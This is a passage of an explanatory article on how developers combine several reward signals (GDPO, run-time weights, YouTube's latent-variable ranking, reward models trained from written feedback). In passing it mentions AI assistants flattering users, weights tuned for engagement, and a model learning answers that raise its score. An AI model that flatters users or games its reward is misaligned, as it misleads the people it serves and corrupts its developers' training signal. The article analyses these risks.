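| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
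| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if the answer is correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if the answer is correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures under either rule for when length counts, but the choice of rule affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of method. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had hardly any effect, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. On some other maths tests, GRPO was slightly more accurate.

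In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2 percent with GRPO and 32.8 percent with GDPO. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Later papers have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026) for writing image prompts and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for search. Liu and colleagues used automatic checks as rewards in these experiments, so the results may not carry over to human feedback, which is noisier.

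### Weights set at run time

A developer can also wait until someone uses the assistant to choose how much weight each signal gets. One way is to draw random weights for each training example, include them in the model's input and use the same weights to calculate the reward. The model learns a range of behaviours, and whoever runs it can choose among them by changing the weights in the input, without retraining.

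Another way is to leave the model unchanged and use the weights to choose among its possible answers, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does for helpfulness and harm. Suppose three candidate answers have helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and harm scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the system picks the answer with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. With $\lambda = 0.25$ it picks the first answer, and with $\lambda = 1$ the second. With $\lambda = 10$ it picks the third, which might be a refusal. The weight has to be high enough to keep out harmful answers, but not so high that the system gives up helpfulness for very little extra safety.

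Run-time weights could help with the kettle question. A user who just wants the letter could get answer A, and one who wants to talk the problem through could get answer B. But the person who sets the weights may not choose well. Over half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study picked the sycophantic assistant, and many users might increase the weight on flattery if they could. If a company sets the weights instead, it could raise the one on engagement without telling anyone.

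### YouTube's three latent variables

The most detailed recent example from a large service is YouTube Shorts, a stream of short videos. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) treats watch time, likes, dislikes, survey answers and other signals as noisy measurements of how much a viewer values a video.

A video's length makes watch time hard to interpret. Someone who watches all of a 15-second video and half of a 60-second one spends twice as long on the second but finishes only the first. Ranking by watch time therefore favours long videos, and ranking by the share watched favours short ones. Likes depend heavily on the viewer's habits.

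For each viewer and video, a neural network uses the information available before the video plays to estimate three latent variables:

- consumption, which reflects how much of the video the viewer is likely to watch
- active response, which reflects how likely the viewer is to do something such as tap a button
- valence, which reflects whether that response would be positive or negative

Three viewers may have the same consumption even though one watches to the end and scrolls on, one watches and taps like, and one watches and taps dislike. Active response distinguishes the first viewer from the other two, and valence distinguishes the like from the dislike.

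The developers decided which latent variables can affect which signals. Consumption alone explains signals such as watch time and completion, while active response and valence together explain explicit feedback. Without these restrictions, the network could mix the three variables in any proportions and predict equally well, so the variables would not necessarily measure what their names describe.

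A second network predicts each signal from only the video's length, the viewer's habits and the circumstances of the session. This is the baseline. For a yes-or-no signal such as a like, the model adds the two parts on the scale of log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{like})}{1 - P(\text{like})} = \text{baseline} + \text{contribution of the latent variables}.$$

Suppose the latent variables add 1 to the log-odds of a like for a particular video. For a viewer who likes 20 percent of videos, the predicted chance of a like rises to 40 percent. For one who likes 1 percent, it rises to only 2.7 percent. The model can therefore assign both viewers the same value for the video, even though one is 15 times as likely to tap the button. This reduces confounding from differences in how often users react.

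The baseline trains on its own loss and the main loss can't change it, so the latent variables must explain mainly what the baseline doesn't. Training also skips missing signals, so an unanswered survey doesn't count as a bad review.

Chang and colleagues compared the model with YouTube's previous system. For watch time, the table shows the typical size of the error. For the other signals, it shows a score for how well each model ranked videos that got the reaction above those that did not, with 1 being perfect. Scores for rare reactions such as dislikes tend to be close to 0.

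| Signal | Previous system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time (lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Like | 0.252 | 0.319 |
| Dislike | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Completion | 0.690 | 0.672 |

The new model predicted likes much better than the old system did, but completion slightly worse. It predicted completion better for videos longer than a minute and worse for shorter ones. Chang and colleagues argue that the old system inflated its score by relying on people's tendency to finish short videos more often. That is plausible, but the new model has only three latent variables, so it may also have lost some real information about completion.

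For likes, the model's baseline alone scored 0.186 and its latent variables alone scored 0.072, compared with 0.319 together. For completion, the latent variables alone scored 0.662, almost as high as the full model's score. So a like depends a lot on who is watching, while completion depends much more on the match between the viewer and the video.

In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent, and other measures the company wanted to protect did not change noticeably. Chang and colleagues don't define the enjoyment measure or give a confidence interval. They replaced the whole earlier system at once, so we can't tell from the test how much of the gain came from separating the latent variables.

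When the model ranks videos, it again reduces everything to one score, which uses valence and consumption but leaves out active response, because someone who is likely to react may react badly. Two videos that differ only in active response therefore get the same score. Active response is still useful during training, where it helps to explain the number of likes and dislikes, so valence can capture their direction. If the developer had merged the signals at the start, there would have been no separate active response variable to leave out of the score.

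Three models trained from scratch gave the variables the same roles. In each one, average valence differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations between videos that viewers liked and videos with negative feedback. This shows that the design is stable, but not that viewers have exactly three kinds of reaction, since the developers chose that number. YouTube uses the score to choose among existing videos, but a chat assistant trained on such a score could learn new kinds of answers that raise it, which this test doesn't cover.

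### Feedback kept as text

All these methods start by turning feedback into numbers. People can specify what was wrong in a written comment, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments to train reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. These models can choose correctly for a bad reason, since even a random guess is right half the time. On a set of human comparisons, the critique was flawed for 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44 percent of one small reward model's.

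The researchers therefore gave the model a bonus when it chose correctly and its critique made the same main points as a human annotator's. A separate language model checked the overlap. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives 64.8 percent, but its seven individual scores average 63.4.) Four language models also judged assistants trained with this reward model against assistants trained without the bonus. Those trained with it won 52 percent of the comparisons and lost 39 percent.

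The comment stays in words until the overlap check reduces it to a yes or no. The reward model then picks one answer. But it has learned to look for the specific faults people mention, and the developer can read its critique to see why it chose that answer. The extra steps lengthened training by 26 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. Human critiques are also expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons that lacked them.

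*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) keeps the meaning of the text for longer. It treats comments such as "the recommendation is not from the 90s" as evidence of requirements, and looks for an option that meets them all without observing a numerical reward. For the appointment reminder, "wrong day" and "too curt" would become two requirements, and neither would count as 13 times as serious as the other. This works well when requirements are strict and compatible. If a user wants a reminder that is very short and very warm, there may be no draft that satisfies both requirements, and the system then needs a way to decide which matters more.

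### What postponing the choice buys

These methods postpone the reduction to one number, which helps when the signals reflect more than one preference, because the developer knows more later on. A multiplier can respond to the current average rating, and a network that takes the prompt as input can distinguish coding from language practice. Keeping the scores separate also lets the developer change the balance later, as Vamplew and colleagues want, without collecting the feedback again. If all the signals reflect one preference, good fixed weights lose nothing, so the developer might as well choose them at the start.

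Separate treatment needs more data, however. Suppose a developer has experts judge 40 answers for each of 50 kinds of task and estimates how continuation correlates with quality in each. Even if there is no real relationship in any task, two or three will show correlations above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance. Weights based on these estimates would reward noise. Pooling all 2,000 answers would reduce the typical error from about 0.16 to 0.02 but hide real differences between tasks. The sensible compromise is to give a task its own weights only when there are enough judged answers to show that it needs them.

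It can also become less clear who is responsible for the trade-off. With fixed weights, someone at the company wrote down how much a thumbs-up counts relative to a rating. With a network that chooses the weights, the trade-off depends on thousands of comparisons by annotators who never saw the weights. With run-time weights, it may depend on a setting that a customer changed. Responsibility is clearer with a floor than with either of these, because someone has to decide that an average rating of 0.7 is good enough.
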